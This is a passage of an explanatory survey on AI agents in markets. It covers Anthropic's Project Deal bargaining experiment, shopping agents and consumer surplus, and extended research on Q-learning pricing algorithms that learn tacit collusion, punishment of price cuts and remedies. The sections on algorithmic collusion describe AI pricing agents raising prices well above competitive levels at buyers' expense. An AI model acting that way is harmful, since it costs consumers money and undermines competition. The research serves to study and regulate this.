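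### When the other side has a better model

An agent can also lose because the other side negotiates better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with people's real belongings. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco each got a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office's Slack channels without consulting anyone.

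Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In the run that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap was about a fifth of the median sale price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. In one case, the same buyer paid the same owner $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

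When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. These averages cover different items, so the comparisons for the same item better measure the size of the advantage.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't compensate for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

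Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The survey was too small to rule out that people noticed a difference. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, and the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to one of about 0.7 points. But people could easily miss a loss of this kind, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

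In this experiment, what one colleague lost, another gained, and chance decided who got the better model. If companies can afford stronger models than their customers, money will mostly flow from customers to companies. Even a model that nobody uses may hurt a user. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found in simulations that making one more model available often helped one party and hurt the other, sometimes only because a regulator changed the market's rules in response.

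### When delegation raises consumer surplus

People who shop for themselves also make mistakes, which an agent can correct. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang work out when this leaves shoppers better off. If prices stay fixed, their ideal agent, which always picks the best product for its user, can't make any shopper worse off. Whether shoppers benefit once prices can change depends on how sellers respond.

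The model has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A platform stocks two of them. Without an agent, shoppers see only those two, and they give too little weight to whichever of price or quality stands out less. In equilibrium, price stands out, so shoppers undervalue quality. The agent can also buy the third product elsewhere.

Suppose the products have qualities of 3, 2 and 1, and shoppers' willingness to pay for each unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars. Shoppers without an agent count quality at half its true worth. The paper's formulas then give these results in dollars, with consumer surplus averaged over all shoppers:

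| Who chooses, and what the platform stocks | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers, from A and C | 54.5 | – | 9.1 | 95.5 |
| Shoppers, from A and B | 30.0 | 10.0 | – | 120.0 |
| The agent, from all three | 57.7 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 102.0 |

Delegation helps shoppers if the platform used to stock A and C, but hurts them if it used to stock A and B. Shoppers who undervalue quality won't pay much extra for it, which forces sellers of similar products to compete hard on price. The agent gives quality its full weight, so the seller of A can charge almost twice as much as it did when the platform also stocked B. If shoppers had already judged quality correctly, delegation would raise consumer surplus in both cases, from 63.2 or 99.0 dollars to 102.0.

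In general, whether delegation raises consumer surplus depends on the quality of B. When the platform stocks A and C, delegation raises surplus if B is good enough, because the agent then gives shoppers a valuable new option that competes with A. When the platform stocks A and B, delegation raises surplus if B is close enough in quality to C, because C then puts downward pressure on B's price. If both stocked products become cheaper, every shopper is at least as well off as before.

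Delegation can benefit both the platform and its shoppers. The platform earns a commission on the products it sells, and when it stocks A and C, delegation raises their combined sales revenue in this example from 32.2 to 33.6 dollars per shopper. When it stocks A and B, revenue rises much more, from 21.0 to 38.0 dollars, but shoppers lose. Guo and colleagues prove that the platform and shoppers can never both gain from delegation when the platform stocks A and B.

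These results assume an agent with perfect knowledge of its user and no bias toward options at the top of the page. They also leave out some of the help a real agent can give, such as cancelling unwanted fees.

Even with a perfect ranking, users who make the final choice themselves can choose badly. In another version of the model, an assistant shows each shopper the two best products. Some shoppers who used to choose A over C now compare A with B, which is closer to A in quality, decide A isn't worth the extra money, and switch to B. They end up worse off than before, although A is still on the list and has become cheaper. An agent that makes the choice itself avoids this mistake.

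## How pricing algorithms learn to charge high prices

Even a perfect buying agent can only choose among the prices sellers offer, so if every seller's pricing agent has learned to charge more, the user pays more. Some economists doubted that pricing software could learn to do this without instructions or communication, because the sellers would have to settle on the same high prices and not undercut each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it could in a simulated market, and much of the later research builds on that experiment.

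### The simulated market

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. Both set their prices at the same moment, and buyers can choose either product or neither. The share of buyers who choose seller i's product is

qᵢ = e^((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here aᵢ is the product's quality, which is 2 for both sellers, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, which is 0. The number μ measures how much buyers' tastes differ. It is 0.25, and at a lower value a small price difference would move more buyers. Economists call this logit demand. Each seller's profit per period, with cost cᵢ, is

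πᵢ = (pᵢ − cᵢ)qᵢ

At the competitive price of about 1.473, each seller serves 47 percent of buyers and earns 0.223. At the monopoly price of about 1.925, each serves 36 percent but earns 0.337. A seller that dropped its price to about 1.67 while its rival stayed at 1.925 would earn 0.41 for one period, so each seller has an incentive to undercut the monopoly price.

The pricing agents could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price).

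### How the agents learned

Before choosing a price, each agent observes the prices that both sellers charged in the last period. This pair of prices is the state, and there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For every state, the agent keeps an estimate for each of its 15 prices, so its table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total profit from charging p in state s and then choosing the price with the highest estimate in each later period. The total discounts later profits by a factor of δ = 0.95 per period.

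The agent starts with no knowledge of demand or of its rival's strategy. After each period it updates the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any price p′ in that state. The learning rate α, set to 0.15, is the weight on the newest experience.

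Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. Staying there earns 0.322 per period, which is worth 0.322 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.44 in total, and the agent's estimate for staying is correct. Its estimate for cutting to 1.62 is 6.50, so it cuts. It earns 0.35 this period, but the best estimate in the new state is only 6.00, because its rival has tended to respond with low prices. The update is

0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.43

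Cutting now looks slightly worse than staying, so the next time both prices are 1.78, the agent will keep its price there.

An agent that always chose the best-looking price would never find out about the others. Each agent therefore picks a random price with probability

ε = e^(−βt)

where t counts the periods and β is 0.000004. All choices are random at first, 67 percent are after 100,000 periods, and only 2 percent are after a million. This gives each entry in the table about 20 random trials. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row.

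### How high prices went

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by profit. With π̄ for the average profit per seller at the end, πᴺ for the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ for the profit at the monopoly price, the profit gain is

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The average gain was 85 percent. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent across combinations of 100 values of α and 100 values of β.

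The collusion index makes the same comparison with prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents, which charged 1.775 on average after training:

(1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.67

The two results are closer than they look. If both sellers charge 1.775, the demand formula gives each a profit of 0.322, which is a profit gain of 0.87. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so sellers can get most of the extra profit by raising prices about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

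Buyers lose more than the sellers gain. With logit demand, average consumer surplus is μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator of the demand formula. It falls from 0.715 at the competitive price to 0.445 at a price of 1.775, a loss of 38 percent. The two sellers together gain 0.198 of the 0.270 that buyers lose, and the remaining 0.072 is deadweight loss.

High prices could mean that the agents had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues checked cases in which collusion can't work. Agents with no memory of past prices can't respond to a rival's cut, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the gaps between the 15 prices could produce alone. The researchers also calculated the best response to each trained agent. In about half of the sessions, both agents were already playing their best response at the prices they had reached, and the average loss from not doing so was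 0.2 percent of profit.

The two agents reached high prices in many ways. They charged the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In the rest, they each settled on a different price or moved through a repeating cycle of prices.

### The forced price cut

To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues took each trained pair and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival followed the strategy it had learned, and the first agent returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

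When both agents had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The agent that had been forced to cut also charged a low price, usually just above its rival's. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods.

The forced price cut raises the first agent's profit by about 0.03 in that period. In the next period, both prices are near 1.54 and the agent earns about 0.25 instead of 0.32, a loss more than twice the gain. Over the whole episode, the cut reduced the agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

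When one agent was forced to cut its price slightly, both agents charged even less in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be odd if prices were simply returning to their earlier level, but makes sense as a punishment. Punishments were also harsher in the settings where profits were higher. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned genuine tacit collusion, in which the threat of a short price war makes undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the fall and recovery in prices in nearly every pair of agents, but dispute that it shows punishment.

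### More sellers, less patience and unequal costs

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time:

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Profit one period later counts for 35% instead of 95% | 16% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
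| Demand varies at random, with the larger shocks tested | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

Patience matters most, because an agent that gives little weight to later profit has no reason to give up the immediate gain from a price cut. A profit gain of 16 percent is close to what the gaps between the prices available to the agent can produce.

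The profit gain falls with more sellers partly because learning becomes harder. Each agent's table grows to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three agents more time to explore, the gain rose to almost 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, but in some newer experiments groups of three or four did about as well as the algorithms.

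Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion, because sellers must agree on how to divide the profit as well as how high to set prices. The agents still coordinated, and the seller with the higher cost got the larger proportional increase in profit. To maximize joint profit, that seller would have had to sell less and leave more of the market to its lower-cost rival.

### Taking turns

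Real sellers seldom change their prices at exactly the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents take turns, so that each price stayed in place for two periods. The products were identical and cost nothing to supply. Every buyer went to the cheaper seller, demand at a price p was 1 − p, and the monopoly price was therefore 0.5. Each agent could respond only to its rival's current price. Because a price lasts for two periods, the part of the update in square brackets becomes

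profit now + δ × profit next period + δ² × highest estimate after that

The agents first had seven prices to choose from. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and in 241 of these both sellers charged the monopoly price. Klein defined the competitive level as the most competitive equilibrium for sellers that take turns, in which each earns about half the monopoly profit. This is a high benchmark, because sellers in a one-off encounter would earn almost nothing.

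Klein also forced a seller to cut its price in the 241 runs that had reached the monopoly price. Prices spiralled down, and the seller that had cut its price lost more than it gained. A few periods later, the price jumped back to the monopoly level.

With 25 possible prices, the agents almost never reached an equilibrium. They undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price, and the cycle began again. The same agent always made the costly jump, and its rival profited by undercutting the new price. Prices at petrol stations often follow similar cycles. Average profits were still above Klein's competitive benchmark, so a market can be expensive for buyers even when its sellers undercut each other most of the time.

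### Would learning take too long?

For typical values of α and β, the agents in the original experiment needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If they set a new price every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Demand, costs and competitors would change long before then, and a company using them would spend much of that time charging random prices.

The wait also conflicts with the agent's objective. When profit loses 5 percent of its weight each period, a dollar earned 100 periods from now is worth less than a cent today, and one earned after 850,000 periods essentially nothing. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". It also objects that the experiment commits both competitors to the same algorithm.

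Calvano and colleagues had already discussed the problem of how long the algorithms take to learn in their 2020 paper. They found that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and pointed out that companies can train their agents offline in a simulated market. A whole training session takes only a few seconds of computing time.

Offline training is limited because an agent learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with others they had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent. The agents kept learning, without random exploration, and settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off and tried 2,000 random pairings, in which the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

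Offline training therefore shortens the time agents need to learn to charge high prices, but doesn't eliminate it. Agents that trained separately still need tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again, which takes months if they set a price every five minutes. Q-learning is unusually slow, however, because it updates one entry in its table of estimates at a time. Other programs can update many related estimates at once, and sellers based on language models don't start with an empty table. Competitors may also buy their software from the same supplier, in which case their agents might already have trained together.

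### Whether people hand over their prices

An algorithm that colludes with copies of itself raises prices only if competing companies use it. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that, in markets with two stations, margins were higher when both had adopted pricing algorithms. When only one had, margins were similar to those under human pricing.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. In their laboratory experiment, 300 participants acted as companies in two-seller markets. Sixty simulated buyers would each pay up to 4 for one unit. They bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices were equal. Participants had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 were competitive, and two sellers who both charged 4 earned 120 each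 per round. Everyone played five games with changing opponents, and each round had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another round.

The algorithm was a Q-learning agent whose strategy was fixed after training. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 in the last round, or if both had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1. A price cut therefore led to one round of low prices, after which both sellers could return to 4. Participants practised against it beforehand, and those who could adopt it saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment.

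A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand over all their decisions for a whole game, and the rest could get recommendations they were free to override.

| What participants could do | Average adoption | Average market price in the last game |
|---|---|---|
| Set their own prices only | – | 3.12 |
| Hand over all decisions | 53% | 2.72 |
| Get recommendations | 82% | 2.22 |

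Access to a collusive algorithm eventually lowered prices. In the first game, prices were higher with full delegation than without an algorithm. Adoption then declined, while participants without an algorithm got better at colluding.

With full delegation, about half of the markets had one participant using the algorithm and one setting prices by hand. In about a third of these markets, the human undercut the algorithm with a price of 3, charged 1 in the next round to get it to return to 4, and then undercut it again. This earns the human an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from charging 4 every round, but it leaves the algorithm's owner with only 15. These participants had practised against the algorithm and knew how it worked, so Normann and colleagues think they wanted to beat their opponents even if it meant earning less. Owners who faced this strategy had reason to regret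 adopting the algorithm, although on average adopting it earned more whatever the opponent chose.

Participants who got recommendations often ignored them. Many charged less than 4 when the algorithm recommended 4, and when it recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 percent of cases. Charging more prolonged the price war, because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both sellers had charged 1. One price war lasted 21 rounds.

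A company that sells thousands of products may care more about profit than about beating a rival, and its managers can't review every price. The participants' interference kept prices down. Whenever both sellers in a market had handed over all their decisions, the price was 4 in every round.

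## Whether punishment or incomplete learning keeps prices high

Pricing agents in simulated markets stop undercutting each other while their prices are still well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that each agent had learned to punish a rival's price cut with a short price war. Other researchers think the agents never learn that undercutting is profitable.

### What a punishment scheme requires

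The economist James Friedman analysed the simplest punishment scheme, now known as grim trigger, in 1971. Both sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them departs from it, and from then on both charge the competitive price forever. In Calvano and colleagues' market, each seller earns 0.337 per period at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the competitive price, while a seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns 0.41 for one period. Undercutting therefore gains 0.073 once and costs 0.114 in every later period. If profit one period later counts for δ times as much as profit now, the threat prevents the cut when

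0.073 ≤ 0.114 × δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.39

The simulated agents had a δ of 0.95, so this threat would have been more than strong enough.

A price war after a price cut doesn't prove that sellers are using a punishment scheme. The punishment must make every departure from the high price unprofitable, including the best one a seller could plan. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the punisher does best by carrying it out. Grim trigger, in which sellers respond to any cut by charging the competitive price forever, is credible because that price is a Nash equilibrium.

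### Agents that learn only from the price they charged

Suppose one seller charges 7 dollars and its rival charges 8. The first seller sees what it earned at 7. If it also understands demand and can see its rival's price, it can work out what it would have earned at any other price. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compared agents that make this calculation with agents that learn only from the price they charged, as Calvano and colleagues' agents did.

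Two sellers offered the same product, which cost 2 to supply, and buyers would pay up to 10. The agents gave no weight to future profit, so the threat of a later price war could not influence them. Agents that calculated the profit from every alternative price quickly settled just above cost. Agents that did not make this calculation settled far higher, in some cases close to the monopoly price.

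Random experimentation lowered prices only a little, even when it lasted twice as long as the original agents had taken to settle. Prices fell much more when agents could assume that lowering a price never reduces sales, because they could then learn from each sale about prices they hadn't tried. Adding sellers also lowered prices, and with five sellers prices rarely settled above the competitive level.

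Asker and colleagues also tested patient agents that remembered past prices. Even the agents that calculated the profit from every alternative price charged supracompetitive prices, though much lower ones than the agents that didn't. Threats of lower future profit partly explained these prices. But agents without memory, which can't punish anyone, also charged high prices when they learned only from the prices they chose, so a significant part of the increase didn't come from punishment.

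Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar diagnosis in a different market. Their agents operated batteries, buying and selling stored energy for profit, and saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin trace this to imperfect exploration rather than to the algorithms' sophistication.

### How two agents' errors can become linked

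Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how an agent with no memory of past prices can keep missing an obvious profit even though it sometimes tries other prices at random.

Suppose each seller can charge a high or a low price. They earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and its rival earns nothing. The low price is always more profitable, whatever the rival does. But two agents that seldom experiment can go through this cycle:

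1. Both charge the high price, so each estimates that it is worth about 3.
2. One agent tries the low price, earns 4 and starts using it.
3. Its rival now earns nothing at the high price and soon switches too. Both earn 1, so their estimates for the low price fall.
4. Their estimates for the high price still mostly reflect the time when both charged it. Once the low price looks worse than that, both go back to the high one.

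Each agent compares its profit when both charge the high price with its profit when both charge the low price. It never compares the two prices with its rival's price held fixed, which is the comparison that matters. Although the agents experiment independently, their errors become correlated because each agent's profit depends on both agents' actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

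The cycle depends on the agents updating their estimates more slowly for rarely used prices. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycle disappears if an agent updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed. They also show that coupling can produce the high prices in Asker and colleagues' market, and can lead advertisers' bidding agents to divide search keywords among themselves.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

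In *Algorithmic collusion*, a 2023 reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accepted that high prices sometimes come from punishment and sometimes from incomplete learning. They call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the agents are merely missing a chance to earn more. They argue that which kind appears depends largely on how the agents explore.

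Asker and colleagues' main experiments used optimistic starting values. Every estimate starts too high, so each price disappoints when the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to another. It stops searching once the estimate for one price stays above the rest. Calvano and colleagues' agents instead explored at random. The reply compares the two methods in a market where the product costs 1 to supply and buyers will pay up to 2, with 1,000 simulations for each setting:

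| Agents | Random exploration | Optimistic starting values |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of past prices | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost | Well above cost |
| Memory, but almost no weight on future profit | Competitive | High |
| Memory and enough weight on future profit | More than 80% of monopoly profit | High |

Agents that explored at random charged high prices only when punishment could work, and they punished a forced price cut. But agents given optimistic starting values charged high prices even when punishment was impossible. The random-exploration results are good evidence that patience and memory matter for agents that explore that way. The original experiment is consistent with this, since the profit gain fell to 16 percent when the discount factor δ was 0.35, just below the level at which grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price.

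Asker and colleagues added experimentation to optimistic starting values and found that it barely helped. The reply replaced those values with experimentation, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. When Calvano and colleagues mixed optimistic starting values with random exploration, prices came closer to cost as exploration got more weight.

A price war after a forced price cut doesn't show that every departure from the high price would be unprofitable. Testing that requires examining more closely what the agents have learned.

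### Testing agents after they stop learning

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the original market and then froze their strategies, so that the agents neither learned nor explored during the tests. They published their results in 2026:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for a period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 946 |
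| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, on average to about 1.51 |
| Pair each agent with a program that punishes any cut forever | 77% of agents undercut the program within four periods |
| Pair agents from different training runs | The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 |
| Calculate the most profitable response to each agent's partner | Profit rose by 17.5% on average |

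The response to a price rise is striking because a seller that moves toward the monopoly price is hardly cheating on a cartel. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in 2022. But the response doesn't rule out punishment, because a grim trigger strategy also responds to any departure, upward or downward. Calvano and colleagues make this point in their reply, though they find it puzzling that agents would learn such a rule by trial and error.

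The recovery of prices after a price war is weaker evidence of a punishment scheme than it looks. Once the agents stop learning, the current pair of prices determines the next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually settle or repeat a cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, every starting point led to the same outcome. Prices would therefore have returned to that outcome after any disturbance, whether or not the agents were punishing each other.

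Training mattered, because agents with random tables returned to their earlier prices in only 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained agents, and took almost three times as long. But returning quickly from any set of prices is not the same as deterring price cuts. The researchers also wrote punishment rules by hand and stored them in tables of the same size, which shows that the agents' tables could have held such a rule if the agents had learned one.

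The test with strangers shows that what the agents had learned worked only with their training partners. Strangers that had settled on the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138, so the failure does not seem to be explained by punishing sellers having learned to defend different prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues had found a similar collapse with 20 prices, and traced it to each agent fitting its strategy too closely to its training partner.

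### How much the best deviation earns

The 17.5 percent gain is the most serious problem for the punishment explanation. For each agent, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the partner's strategy fixed and calculated the best possible plan, including how the agent should respond once the partner reacted. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following such a plan, and only one pair had both agents doing so. A seller usually loses money if it cuts its price for one period and then returns to its learned strategy, but a seller that planned further ahead could profit from departing from that strategy.

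This result seems to conflict with the original experiment, where agents lost an average of only 0.2 percent of profit by not playing their best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier calculation as testing a single change of price, after which the agent returns to its learned strategy. An agent can pass that test and still miss a more profitable series of price changes. If the earlier calculation did allow for longer plans, the two results do conflict, possibly because the agents were trained differently.

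Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for exactly two million steps and restarted it from random prices every 10,000 steps, whereas the original agents learned without interruption until their preferred prices stopped changing. To check whether this mattered, they retrained five pairs under the original rules and repeated the tests. In all five, a forced price cut still led to a price war and was unprofitable. The best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. The profitable departure therefore wasn't just a product of the new setup, but the gain was about two fifths smaller than under that setup, and five pairs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

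They think fading exploration is the explanation. As the agents experiment less, they gain experience only near the prices they usually charge. Their estimates for other prices rest on old or scarce data, so neither agent discovers the plan that would earn it more. If so, giving agents more prices to learn about without more training should weaken coordination. The index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues had found a much smaller effect. Their profit gain with 100 prices was 70 percent, while an index of 0.24 implies about 37 percent by the demand formula. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on how long the agents train.

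In smaller markets, Q-learning can produce strategies that deter undercutting. The algorithm that Normann and colleagues gave to participants chose among only six prices, and every strategy for undercutting it earned less than cooperating. In Klein's market with seven prices, most runs also ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level. The finding that agents fail to try profitable price changes therefore applies to one market and one learning method, and may not hold where there is less to learn.

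### High prices without a threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a market where prices are high with neither punishment nor a failure to find the most profitable strategy. Both explanations above assume that high prices require one or the other.

Two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to supply. Buyers will pay up to 1 and always choose the cheaper seller, so the competitive price is close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. The second draws its price at random from a fixed distribution each round, so it can't respond to the first seller.

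Suppose the second seller's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges p, it wins the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its algorithm will learn to charge about 0.50, which earns 0.25. The second seller then wins when its price is below 0.50, which happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

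The second seller can do much better with a different distribution. Let its price exceed p with probability

P(price > p) = 1 / (e × p), for p between 1/e and 1

where e is about 2.718. Every price from 0.37 up to just below 1 now earns the first seller about 1/e, or 0.37. With a tiny adjustment, the second seller can make the top of that range slightly more profitable, and the first seller's algorithm will learn to charge almost 1. The second seller undercuts it 63 percent of the time and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price.

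Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed this average for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They also proved a weaker but more general result. Whenever the first seller has no regret and the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however finely the sellers can set prices. Both sellers earn substantial profits. If the first seller's algorithm also has no swap regret, the second seller's best fixed price distribution gives an equilibrium in which neither seller could gain much by switching algorithms.

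However, the second seller holds back from undercutting. When the first seller charges 0.50, the second could earn almost 0.50 instead of 0.125 by charging slightly less. It would soon lose that gain because the first seller's algorithm would learn to charge less too. Ordinary learning therefore deters undercutting somewhat as a threat would, even though nobody designed it to.

*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) objects that this isn't collusion. Collusion requires at least two sellers that could reasonably have acted otherwise, but the first seller is doing what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand looks stable. Only the second seller is behaving non-competitively. On this view, a strategy that maximizes profit over the whole repeated game is the conduct a regulator should restrain. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* notes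 that an audit based on swap regret would catch the second seller.

The disagreement is partly about what to call this conduct, but it affects whom a regulator would hold responsible. Hartline also warns that it can be hard to tell a seller that manipulates its rival from one that sets prices naively, so a regulator that wants competitive prices may have to act against both.

### When learning leads to competitive prices

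If both sellers simply learn, prices often fall to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this in their market for two sellers using no-regret, mean-based algorithms, which favour the price that would have earned the most so far. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) extends the result to other kinds of demand, including the logit demand in Calvano and colleagues' market. When all sellers have the same costs and use mean-based algorithms, prices settle at the competitive level or very close to it.

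Bichler and colleagues also tested popular algorithms that the proof doesn't cover. They let two sellers choose among 21 prices for 250,000 rounds and ran each version ten times. Nearly every combination ended close to the competitive price, although the agents learned only from the profit they earned at the price they charged. This kind of learning is therefore not enough on its own to cause high prices.

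The main exception occurred when both sellers used an algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB). UCB rates a price more favorably when it has seldom tried it. Two copies tend to try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how much it could earn by undercutting the other. Prices varied widely from run to run, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When one seller used UCB and the other used a different algorithm, prices were competitive or only slightly higher.

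These algorithms don't condition their prices on what a rival charged last period, so they can't learn to punish a rival as Q-learning with memory might. The results also depend on every seller using a learning algorithm. If one seller deliberately exploits how its rival learns, prices can rise again, as they did with the random prices above.

### How Q-learning can lock in a high price

For Q-learning agents that remember the last period's prices, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove when high prices become permanent. Their agents experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. In the simplest case, both sellers have just charged the same high price when experimentation ends. They keep charging it forever if two conditions hold for each of them:

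- The high price has the highest estimate.
- No other price has an estimate above the true value of charging the high price forever.

Suppose both sellers charge about 1.78, which is worth 6.44 to each of them in the long run. A better plan that begins with a price cut might be worth 7.57, or 17.5 percent more. If a seller's agent estimates the value of the cut at only 6.00, it will keep charging 1.78. Because it never tries the cut, it never corrects the estimate.

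Chica and colleagues also prove that this can happen to agents that start with every estimate at zero. In their proof, all sellers happen to choose the high price in every period of experimentation, so they learn nothing about undercutting. The chance of this rises with faster learning, less exploration and higher profits at the high price. It is at most one in 50,625 for two sellers with 15 prices, but this is only one of many routes to a permanently high price. The proof therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how common it is. The same process can also lock in the competitive price.

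The agents' tables may or may not contain a punishment. Under one possible table, an agent charges the high price whatever its rival did, which the rival could easily exploit. Under another, the agent plays grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. The two tables produce identical prices as long as neither seller departs from the high price, so an investigator with only market data could not tell them apart.

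### Why the cause matters for remedies

High prices cost buyers the same whether the agents punish each other or have merely failed to learn. But a change that fixes one problem may do nothing about the other:

| What keeps prices high | What could lower them | What might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment of price cuts | Stopping agents from reacting to rivals' past prices | Agents that learn faster |
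| Agents that never learn undercutting pays | Calculating the profit from other prices, or better exploration | A ban on retaliation |
| One seller exploiting another's learning | Checking each seller's conduct separately | A ban on threats |

Better algorithms could therefore make prices lower or higher, because they may both find profitable price cuts that simpler ones miss and get better at punishing rivals' cuts. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit agents that only seem to collude, which suggests that technical progress could solve part of the problem. But Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which a more advanced learning algorithm reached genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning.

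Separating agents that trained together is another possible remedy, since agents that have stopped learning coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners. The benefit may be temporary, though, because agents that keep learning can coordinate again. Separation also may not work for every design. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that prices stayed high after a change of partner when each agent could see only its own last price.

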